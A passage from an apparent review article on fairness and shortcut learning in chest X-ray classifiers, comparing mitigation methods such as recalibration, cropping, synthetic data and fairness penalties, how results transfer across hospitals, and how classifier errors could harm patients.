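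Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the backbone and retrains the final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of each combination of shortcut and disease. Kina and Petersen tested it on CheXpert, with pneumothorax as the disease and drains as the shortcut. They scored each classifier by the harmonic mean of its AUROCs on aligned and misaligned cases, which is low if either is low. DFR raised this score from 0.37 to 0.56 for a DenseNet-121. The score fell for two frozen foundation models, from 0.69 to 0.68 for MedSigLIP and from 0.75 to 0.71 for MedImageInsight.

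Their own proposal corrects the finished scores. Since standard training calibrates each drain group to its own prevalence of pneumothorax, the correction recalibrates both groups to a common one. A score *r* from a group with prevalence π_*g* becomes, at the reference prevalence π*,

f(*r*) = (π*/π_*g*) *r* / [(π*/π_*g*) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_*g*)) (1 − *r*)]

If 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, the classifier gives a score of 0.75 to a patient with a drain whose lungs show no evidence either way. At a reference prevalence of 50%, the first term is (0.50/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and the second is (0.50/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A patient without a drain whose lungs are equally uninformative has a score of 0.25, which is also corrected to 0.5.

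The faint pneumothorax from the earlier example scored 0.86 with a drain and 0.40 without. The formula turns both scores into 0.67, the score based on the lungs alone. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now catches the untreated patient. The choice of reference prevalence affects where the threshold should be, but not how the classifier ranks patients.

The formula works exactly only if the original scores are well calibrated, and scores from real networks often aren't. Kina and Petersen therefore fit a separate calibration curve for each drain group on validation images, weighted so that ill and healthy patients count equally. The results on CheXpert were:

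| Network | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

For the DenseNet, recalibrated standard training gave the best result of any method tested. Retraining the final layer with DFR and then recalibrating gave a harmonic mean of only 0.62. Recalibrated standard training also did best on SIIM-ACR, where the misaligned AUROC had been 0.50, beating even a method that trains the network with boxes drawn around the disease.

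Calibration curves that rise with the score can't change the order of patients within a drain group, only shift the two groups relative to each other. The DenseNet must therefore have been detecting signs of pneumothorax before calibration, even though the drain outweighed them in its scores. Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut had damaged the final layer and not the features. That seems right for this network, since a backbone that had learned only to recognise drains would have ended up near 0.5.

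The correction seems to have gone too far with the foundation models. Afterwards, both did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones, as if a drain now counted as evidence against a pneumothorax. This could be chance, because both models were tested on the same small set of cases.

That test set had 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. An AUROC of 0.73 based on 25 ill and 25 healthy patients has a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, but many of the differences between methods could be. The correlation in the training data was also artificial, so we can't infer from the experiment how much recalibration would improve a classifier trained on unmodified CheXpert data.

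The biggest practical limit is that the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If the patient who scored 0.86 had an unrecorded drain, the software would apply the correction for patients without drains and raise the score to 0.95 instead of lowering it to 0.67. A drain detector could supply the information, but Kina and Petersen discarded the images that their detector classified with low confidence, and a hospital has to assess every patient. Before the method could be used on MIMIC-CXR, someone would have to label the drains.

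Kina and Petersen also offer a version that avoids this problem. It adds a term to the training penalty:

L = L_standard + λ × ½ (σ₁ + σ₀)

σ₁ is the spread between the average scores of ill patients with and without a drain, and σ₀ is the same for healthy patients. Training requires drain labels, but using the classifier afterwards does not. With the DenseNet, this beat all the other methods that act during training, including adversarial training. With MedImageInsight, it beat recalibration too (a harmonic mean of 0.83 against 0.80), though recalibration was better with MedSigLIP (0.81 against 0.76).

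All of these results depend on careful tuning. Each method's settings were chosen from 50 trials, using validation images with drain labels. Even Just Train Twice, which supposedly needs no such labels, was tuned with them. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut would probably benefit less from it.

Hospitals usually have the patient's age and sex on file, which is the information needed to recalibrate by group. Recalibrating each age group to a "no finding" prevalence of 50% would give a young patient and one over 80 the same score of 0.5 when their X-rays are equally uninformative, instead of 0.63 and 0.23. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the score should describe the image or estimate the patient's risk.

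### Cropping, masking and distorting the image

Changing the image requires no labels for the shortcut, which makes it attractive for cues like race that are spread over the whole X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 on 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, and tried three ways of preparing the images. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping kept only a rectangle containing the lungs. CLAHE evened out the contrast in small tiles. To measure how much information about race the model's features contained, they trained a new final layer to predict race from them, as in SPLIT.

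| Preparation | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnostic AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Masking lowered accuracy too much on CheXpert. The two researchers recommend cropping, which they describe as an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning while keeping diagnostic performance.

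There is little evidence that cropping makes classifiers rely less on race. It did not reduce the AUROC for predicting race on MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC did fall on CheXpert, but this may be because the layer that predicted race was trained on MIMIC-CXR and transferred less well to cropped images from another hospital. Even a real drop in how much race information the classifier encoded wouldn't prove that it had been using race. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035.

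Cropping may be more useful against cues at the edge of the image, such as the letters that technicians place beside the patient. It can't remove a chest drain, because the drain runs through the part of the image that is kept.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) distorted 194,359 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR by rotating them up to 90 degrees, slanting them, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size, and applying a fisheye effect. They expected a network to rely less on race if race became about as hard to recognise as disease.

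The distortions lowered the AUROC of networks trained to recognise race from 0.948 to 0.776, but lowered the AUROC for detecting findings only from 0.744 to 0.724. Sex remained easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.986.

The effect on fairness was much smaller. Wang and colleagues report that disparities in error rate fell by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. The underlying numbers on MIMIC-CXR are less impressive:

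| Disparity between groups | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, race | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Error rate, age | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Error rate, sex | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| AUROC, race | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| AUROC, age | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| AUROC, sex | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The confidence intervals are much wider than any of these changes. The interval for the racial disparity in error rate on the original images runs from 0.010 to 0.100. The AUROC gap between age groups, which was already the largest, grew.

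The distortions can also help without retraining. The team made 12 distorted copies of each test image and averaged the classifier's scores across them. This reduced the racial disparity in error rate to 0.047 but increased the disparity in precision from 0.044 to 0.060. If race had been a major cause of the gaps, making race so much harder to recognise should have narrowed them more.

### Generating or collecting more data

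Another way to balance a dataset is to generate the missing images. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned CheXpert's labels into captions and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a program that creates images from text. They then generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each label.

Adding synthetic images to the real training images improved accuracy on real test images. For a ResNet-50 already trained on X-rays and reports, the AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.841 on CheXpert and from 0.813 to 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR. Training on synthetic images alone also gave higher AUROCs than training on real images alone, at 0.832 on CheXpert and 0.824 on MIMIC-CXR.

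As the share of synthetic training images rose from 0 to 100%, the reported difference in performance between racial groups shrank from 0.062 to 0.010, and between age groups from 0.058 to 0.008. But the overall AUROC in this analysis was between 0.911 and 0.932, well above what the same design achieved on any of the real test sets and closer to its results on synthetic test images, where the AUROC reached 0.902. Part of the gain in fairness may therefore come from testing on generated images, which could be easier to classify and more uniform across groups than images of real patients.

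A generator can also copy the shortcuts in its training data. If most CheXpert images labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain, a request for a pneumothorax will often produce an image with a drain. In principle, the caption can control whether the drain appears, and the team's captions could include or leave out support devices. But the generator was unreliable with more specific instructions, such as where to place a pacemaker.

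Collecting more real images avoids these problems but costs more, so it helps to know which patients to look for. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool for this purpose. It takes a small sample, here 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from White patients, and trains a network to compress and reconstruct the classifier's features. It uses how quickly the reconstruction improves with more images to estimate how many images of each group are needed to learn a given finding. It then makes the same estimate for both groups combined. If the combined estimate is lower than either group's own, the tool recommends collecting equal numbers from both. If it is higher, the tool recommends concentrating on the group that is harder to learn.

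The team followed these recommendations to build training sets of 30,000 images, drawing on public collections that include MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, without separating the results by dataset. They report that the racial gap in AUROC shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The AUROCs of a ResNet-50 for some of the findings show how differently a gap can close:

| Finding | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
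|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For atelectasis, the classifier improved substantially for Black patients and got no worse for White patients. The 96.5% reduction in the gap was for an enlarged heart, where the gap was already very small. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the classifier got worse for White patients. For consolidation, it got worse for both groups.

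The benefits were also much smaller with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that was more accurate. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of patients. For pneumothorax, where the gap was largest, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.808 for White patients and from 0.744 to 0.737 for Black patients, so the gap shrank by only 0.003.

### Equal because everyone does worse

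Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme form of the same problem on MIMIC-CXR. They tested three methods that penalise a model during training when its scores for patients with the same label differ by ethnicity. One used an adversary, one matched the groups' average scores, and one matched the whole distribution of scores. With a strong enough penalty, all three equalised the true and false positive rates for "no finding" across ethnic groups.

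No group benefited. Whenever the true positive rate rose, the false positive rate rose with it, AUROC fell considerably, and calibration got worse. This can happen because a classifier that gives every patient the same score has no gap between groups, and a strong penalty pushes the network toward such scores if training doesn't produce a better way to make the groups equal. The objection to such methods is that they satisfy a definition of fairness by missing more disease or raising more false alarms, without helping the patients who were worse off.

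Zhang and colleagues respond by proposing a different goal. Under minimax fairness, the best classifier *h* is the one with the lowest error in its worst-off group:

*h** = argmin over *h* of max over *g* of ε_*g*(*h*)

Making results worse for the better-served group doesn't improve a classifier's score on this measure. A hospital that still wanted equal error rates could start with a minimax classifier and deliberately worsen the other groups' results. Turning an equal-error classifier into a minimax one is much harder. The researchers also recommend choosing a model in which no group could do better without another doing worse. They accept that some gaps will remain, for example because other illnesses make older patients' X-rays harder to read.

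This is a better goal, but it still requires a method that can reach it. GroupDRO optimizes nearly the same objective, and it did not significantly improve results for the worst-off group in the team's own tests.

Another reply is that some of the lost performance came from the shortcuts themselves. Kina and Petersen's extra training term is almost the same as the penalty for average scores that hurt performance so much in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, yet it improved the drain classifier on the most important cases, patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Recalibration also lowered the DenseNet's AUROC on aligned cases from 0.995 to 0.73, but much of the original figure depended on the drain. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on data with the same correlations as the training data, where giving up any useful cue lowers measured performance. Janizek and colleagues saw this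 effect earlier when they discouraged a pneumonia classifier from using projection, which lowered its AUROC on CheXpert and raised it on MIMIC-CXR.

This reply is convincing for drains and projection, but it can't fully explain the results for ethnicity. Undoing a uniform shift in a group's scores wouldn't lower the AUROC within that group, yet the within-group AUROC fell in the MIMIC-CXR experiment. This suggests that the penalty also removed information about the disease.

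Sutariya and Petersen argue that fairness and accuracy don't have to conflict, but their cropping experiment supports this only weakly. Better examples are the atelectasis result from Gulamali and colleagues and resampling on CheXpert, which raised the AUROC for effusion from 0.79 to 0.88 even on the original test set. In the first case the training data had too few informative images of one group, and in the second it had an artificial link between effusion and sex. Better data could repair both faults. If a gap comes from wrong test labels or from disease that is harder to see in one group, penalizing the gap doesn't fix the cause, and the easiest way for the network to reduce the gap may be to do worse on the patients it had classified accurately.

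## Does a model made fair at one hospital stay fair at another?

A model made fair at one hospital often does not stay fair at another. In the largest test so far, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were also more accurate on X-rays from elsewhere, but those with smaller gaps between patient groups did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. The best predictor of fairness at a new hospital was how little information a classifier's features contained about patients' age, sex or race. The study can't establish by itself that encoding this information causes the gaps.

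### 3,456 classifiers and five outside datasets

The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, each to predict one of four labels: "no finding", effusion, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. They considered four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined) and six training methods: standard training, resampling, GroupDRO (which gives extra weight to errors in the worst-off group), two adversarial methods that remove group information from the features (DANN and CDANN), and averaging the network's weights during training. With 12 settings per method and three random starting points per setting, they trained 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 classifiers.

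They then tested the classifiers on five other collections, which differ from MIMIC-CXR in both patients and labels:

| Dataset | Images | Over 80 (%) | Black (%) | "No finding" (%) | Effusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,167 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| CheXpert | 222,792 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 38.6 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 0.9 | Not recorded | 53.8 | 11.9 |
| SIIM-ACR | 11,582 | 0.9 | Not recorded | No label | No label |
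| PadChest | 144,478 | 22.6 | Not recorded | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | 6,354 | 5.1 | Not recorded | 41.2 | 7.5 |

Since CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, every external result about race comes from Stanford.

The fairness gap was the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For "no finding", this is the underdiagnosis rate, and for the three diseases, it is the share of cases missed. The team compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

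### Closing the gaps on MIMIC-CXR

With standard training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. The team measured encoding much as SPLIT does, by predicting the attribute from each classifier's frozen features. Among classifiers with an AUROC of at least 0.7, those that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps:

| Label | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with the gap (*R*) |
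|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Squaring *R* shows that about two thirds of the variation in the gap goes along with encoding for age and "no finding", and about one third for sex and pneumothorax. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only about 25 to 30 points, so the exact figures are less certain than one might expect from the total of 3,456 classifiers. The pattern still looks reliable, because when the team trained networks on all 14 labels at once, the correlation was positive for every combination of label and attribute.

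Several corrections worked well on data from the same hospital. Under standard training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar. Zhang and colleagues had found that equalising error rates between ethnic groups on MIMIC-CXR helped nobody, but they raised the penalty for unequal error rates until the gap vanished. Yang and colleagues highlight the best compromises between accuracy and fairness among 216 classifiers for each label and attribute.

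Their corrections also had drawbacks that AUROC doesn't measure. Fairer classifiers for "no finding" had a lower F1 score and lower average precision, and their calibration differed more between groups. The team measured calibration error by sorting the scores into bands and averaging the distance between the scores and the actual frequencies. Classifiers with a smaller gap in underdiagnosis tended to have a larger gap in calibration error, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined.

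The conflict arises because the label is more common in some groups than in others. In the earlier example of a young patient and one over 80 with equally uninformative X-rays, the calibrated "no finding" scores were 0.63 and 0.23. Scoring both 0.5 treats them alike but understates the young patient's chance of being healthy by 13 points and overstates the old patient's by 27. The conflict is weaker for yes-or-no answers. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at a chosen threshold.

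### What carried over to other hospitals

For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, Yang and colleagues checked whether a classifier's results on MIMIC-CXR predicted its results on the outside data. For AUROC, the correlation was high in all 16. For the fairness gap, the correlation was negative in five combinations, positive but below 0.5 in three, and higher in the other eight. These correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax with sex and race combined. In that last case, the classifier that was fairest on MIMIC-CXR would tend to be one of the less fair ones at another hospital.

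The team merged the five outside collections, which weakens this test. Patients over 80 make up 22.6% of PadChest images but only 0.9% of those in ChestX-ray14, so comparing old with young patients in the merged set partly compares hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of their 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC, although none had one within MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. The typical racial gap in false positive rate was 21 points in the pooled data, compared with 12 and 6 points within the two hospitals. But merging can't explain the result of −0.50, because that result requires race labels, which only the CheXpert images have.

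Lotfinia and colleagues also provide evidence from single hospitals. They trained each classifier on data from all the hospitals and gave it one threshold, then looked for differences in false positive rate between women and men:

| Test images | Classifiers tested | Significant gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 36 |
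| ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 |

The ChestX-ray14 test set has only 2,797 patients, so a modest gap could easily go undetected there. Still, the same classifiers at the same thresholds clearly had a gap more often in some places than in others.

Gaps can also persist from one hospital to the next. In the 2025 study of CheXzero, Yang and colleagues found that the disparities they had seen on MIMIC-CXR remained on CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and VinDr-CXR. Improvements, however, can depend on where they are measured. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained first on computer-generated X-rays and then on real ones. On MIMIC-CXR, this hardly changed the performance gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but on outside data the gap shrank by 16% on average and AUROC rose by 7.3%.

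The result also depends on the measure used. In the same experiments, the underdiagnosis gap between groups defined by sex and race shrank from 26.0 to 21.0 points on MIMIC-CXR and from 12.3 to 9.9 on CheXpert. The before-and-after confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, so the remedy in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* is promising but unproven.

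### Breaking down a changed gap

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into three parts. For women and men, the formula is:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in the rate for women − change in the rate for men

For example, they trained a "no finding" classifier on CheXpert with standard training and then applied it to MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rates of women and men differed by an insignificant 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving women's rate 3.2 points higher. (The published figures, −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8, add up to 3.0, probably because of rounding or a reversed sign.) Nearly all of the new gap therefore arose because the move raised women's rate more than men's. Uneven changes between groups also contributed substantially to the gaps in the other cases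 the team examined.

The formula is true by definition, so it locates the change without explaining it, but it does help narrow down the causes. A difference in how many women are ill would not by itself change their underdiagnosis rate. Either ill women's X-rays must look different at the other hospital, perhaps because the women have other diseases, or the labels must differ, or the threshold must have moved. A difference in labels is plausible because "No finding" applies to 39.8% of MIMIC-CXR images and 10.0% of CheXpert images, which suggests that it may not mean quite the same thing in both.

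The choice of threshold may also have affected the results. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score. If this included the outside datasets, their test represents a hospital that has labelled enough of its own images to set a threshold. A hospital that keeps the developer's threshold could see much larger changes.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 kept most of its ability to rank images on CheXpert, where its average AUROC over eight findings was 0.824, down from 0.857. But at the original thresholds, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 40.9% to 13.6%, even though the AUROC for both findings was still above 0.82. Detection can also increase on new data. A second network detected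 70.0% of atelectasis cases on CheXpert, up from 49.5% on its original dataset.

The experiment didn't compare patient groups, but a classifier that detects only 0.8% of edema cases misses almost all of them in every large group, so the difference in miss rates between groups is close to zero. Judged by that difference, the classifier would look fairer at the new hospital than at the old one, even though it had become useless for detecting edema.

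### Choosing a classifier for a hospital nobody has tested

A developer usually has to pick a classifier before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for picking one using only data from the training hospital. They first discarded classifiers whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best one from standard training. They then used each rule to pick one of the rest, for example the one with the smallest fairness gap, the best overall performance, or the features that least predicted the demographic attribute. They compared the chosen classifier's fairness gap on an outside dataset with the smallest gap that any candidate achieved there.

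They repeated this in 42 settings, each a combination of dataset, label and attribute. On average, the two rules that minimised encoding of the attribute gave smaller gaps on outside data than the rule that minimised the gap on the training hospital's own data. In a separate comparison of training methods, DANN had the smallest gaps on outside data.

This advice is useful, but the statistics overstate its certainty. The reported p-value for the best rule against the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the team probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same settings as independent observations. Many of the settings also share images. Only eight of the 42 settings involve race, all of them on CheXpert, so the advice rests mainly on results for age and sex.

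### Does encoding cause the gaps?

The correlation between encoding of the attribute and unfairness doesn't show that one causes the other, because the training method can change both. DANN is meant to reduce encoding, but it also changes the scores directly. Parikh and colleagues prove that if the features have the same distribution in every group, the scores do too, and the classifier marks the same share of each group as positive. Matching the score distributions can narrow a gap in error rates whether or not the classifier was using the attribute as a shortcut.

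Reducing how much a classifier encodes about demographics does not always make it fairer, because taken far enough, this creates new errors. A classifier that encodes nothing about age marks the same share of each age group as positive. When that share is the same for two groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them. In MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" is 40 percentage points more common at ages 18 to 40 than over 80, so the error rates for these two groups would add up to at least 40%.

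Parikh and colleagues also tested this on CheXpert, after removing half of the women with the disease to widen the difference in prevalence between the sexes. They compared standard training with two methods of hiding a patient's sex. One made the features similar for women and men overall, and the other made them similar for women and men with the same label.

| Finding and method | AUROC | AUROC for recognising sex | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
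|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, standard training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, alike overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema, alike within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, standard training | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, alike overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, alike within each label | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both methods left about the same amount of information about sex in the features, but the gap in error rates was two to five times as large with one method as with the other. Such gaps must therefore depend on more than how strongly a classifier encodes an attribute.

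Removing demographic information while leaving the rest of the set-up unchanged gives stronger evidence of causation. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, did this on CheXpert with two frozen foundation models. They erased most of the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract from the features, then retrained small classifiers on what remained. Patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group, and erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. AUROC dropped by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

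The gap also shrank less with RAD-DINO, which kept more information about age. After erasure, a nonlinear network could still recognise age from RAD-DINO's features with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. This is consistent with the classifiers using age, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Erasing age may also have removed signs of disease that are common in old patients. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points below the largest group's rate to 3.5 points above it, so some of the underdiagnosis moved from young patients to very old ones.

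For race, the evidence is much weaker. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. Yang and colleagues' data also suggest other causes. When they evened out age, race and disease prevalence in the test images, some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained. Encoding of age therefore probably causes part of the age gap, but the cause of the racial gap is still unclear.

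Even if encoding group information causes little of the gap at the training hospital, there is good reason to expect that encoding less of it will help at other hospitals. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless when the test data match the training data. Ideal standard training keeps features linked to age only if they help predict the label beyond what the signs of disease reveal, so removing them makes predictions worse on similar data. That loss can disappear only where those features no longer help, as may happen at a new hospital where the link between age and disease is different.

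Which method of removing group information still works at a new hospital depends on what differs between the hospitals. Parikh and colleagues prove that if only the prevalence of disease in each group changes, making features alike across groups within each label still works, but making them alike overall does not. They confirmed this on tabular records, not X-rays. The proof assumes that patients with the same group and label look the same at both hospitals. The jump in women's underdiagnosis when models move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR suggests that they may not.

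## How could these errors harm patients?

A wrong score harms a patient only if it changes what someone does. A doctor might read the X-ray late or abandon a correct suspicion, or the X-ray might go unread. Nearly all the evidence is about errors rather than injuries, so most of the harm has to be inferred.

| Use of the classifier | What can happen to an ill patient it clears | Who could still catch the error |
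|---|---|---|
| Sorting the reading queue | The X-ray waits at the back | The radiologist who eventually reads it |
| Second opinion for a radiologist | The radiologist drops a correct suspicion | The same radiologist |
| Support for a doctor without a radiologist | The doctor sends the patient home | A radiologist, if one reads the X-ray later |
| Automatic reporting of normal X-rays | The patient gets a normal report | The treating doctor, if the symptoms don't fit |

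False alarms also harm patients. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI findings with radiologists' reports, gives the examples of an unnecessary CT scan and, at worst, a chest tube for a pneumothorax that isn't there. If a product behaved like the classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR, old patients would suffer most of this harm.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), a large randomised trial, switched AI queue sorting on or off by the day for 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without. If moving an X-ray forward saves so little time, moving one back probably adds little delay, at least where the later steps take weeks. That reasoning doesn't apply to an emergency department. The results also combine all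 patients, and with 558 cancers in total the trial could easily miss a delay confined to one small group.

### Sixty more patients per thousand

Glocker and colleagues measured underdiagnosis rates of 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients on MIMIC-CXR, a gap that mostly disappeared when they matched the groups by age and disease. Among 1,000 patients with an abnormality in each group, the classifier misses it in 250 Black patients and 190 White patients, a difference of 60. If one in five people who get an X-ray has an abnormality, the difference is 12 per 1,000 people X-rayed.

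How many of the 60 are harmed depends on what the classifier missed. An old rib fracture rarely matters, but a small lesion may be a cancer that is still curable. In the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the patients wrongly cleared had lung lesions more often than other ill patients did, which is worrying. Suppose that one missed abnormality in ten needs prompt treatment (an invented figure). That would be 25 patients in the worse-served group and 19 in the other. Whether they are harmed depends on whether a radiologist still reads the image and how much the radiologist trusts the software.

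### Readers who follow wrong output

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the images showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but a researcher had made up the results and included 12 errors.

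Four of the errors were cancers labelled "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. The other eight were healthy patients labelled "abnormal", for whom unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. These numbers are rough. One radiologist realised the story was false and was left out of the analysis, so the rate of missed cancers in each session is based on 20 readings.

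The way the software presented its results seemed to matter. Radiologists' misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when a box marked each suspicious area, even though the four cancers the software missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes freed attention for the other images, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped. Radiologists also ordered more unnecessary follow-up when they believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0% against 80.5%). They may have had good reason to be careful, since *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

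Experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. A junior doctor working without a radiologist therefore stands to benefit most from the software, but is also the most vulnerable to its errors.

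Applying the miss rates from Bernstein and colleagues to the patients who need prompt treatment gives:

| Who reads the X-ray after the classifier clears it | Missed, worse-served group | Missed, better-served group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| A radiologist swayed by the output (misses 33%) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| A radiologist who ignores it (misses 2.7%) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

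The radiologist's reading reduces the difference in missed patients between the two groups, but the worse-served group still has about a third more in every row. This assumes that radiologists catch the same share of the classifier's errors in both groups, which may be optimistic if the cases the classifier misses are also hard for humans.

A second human reader is another safeguard. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested three programs as replacements for the first of the two doctors who read each X-ray in Japanese lung cancer screening. The programs found 62.5% to 77.3% of the suspicious lesions, while the first doctors found 59.3%. The programs also made 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 normal examinations, compared with 2 for the doctors. All three programs did worst on the faintest lesions, so the second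 doctor would need to check most carefully the areas the software had left unmarked.

### When nobody reads the normal X-rays

With automatic reporting, no radiologist reads the X-rays that the classifier clears. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine the idea for the United Kingdom, where the law still requires a human to sign the report. They point out that hospitals normally find reading errors by auditing discrepancies between reports, which is impossible without a human report. Waiting for doctors to report harm is a poor substitute, because few incidents with medical devices get reported. Even when the X-ray is normal, a report that ignores the clinical history can mislead. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

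Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such systems. Their counts show that a low miss rate and a trustworthy "normal" are different things:

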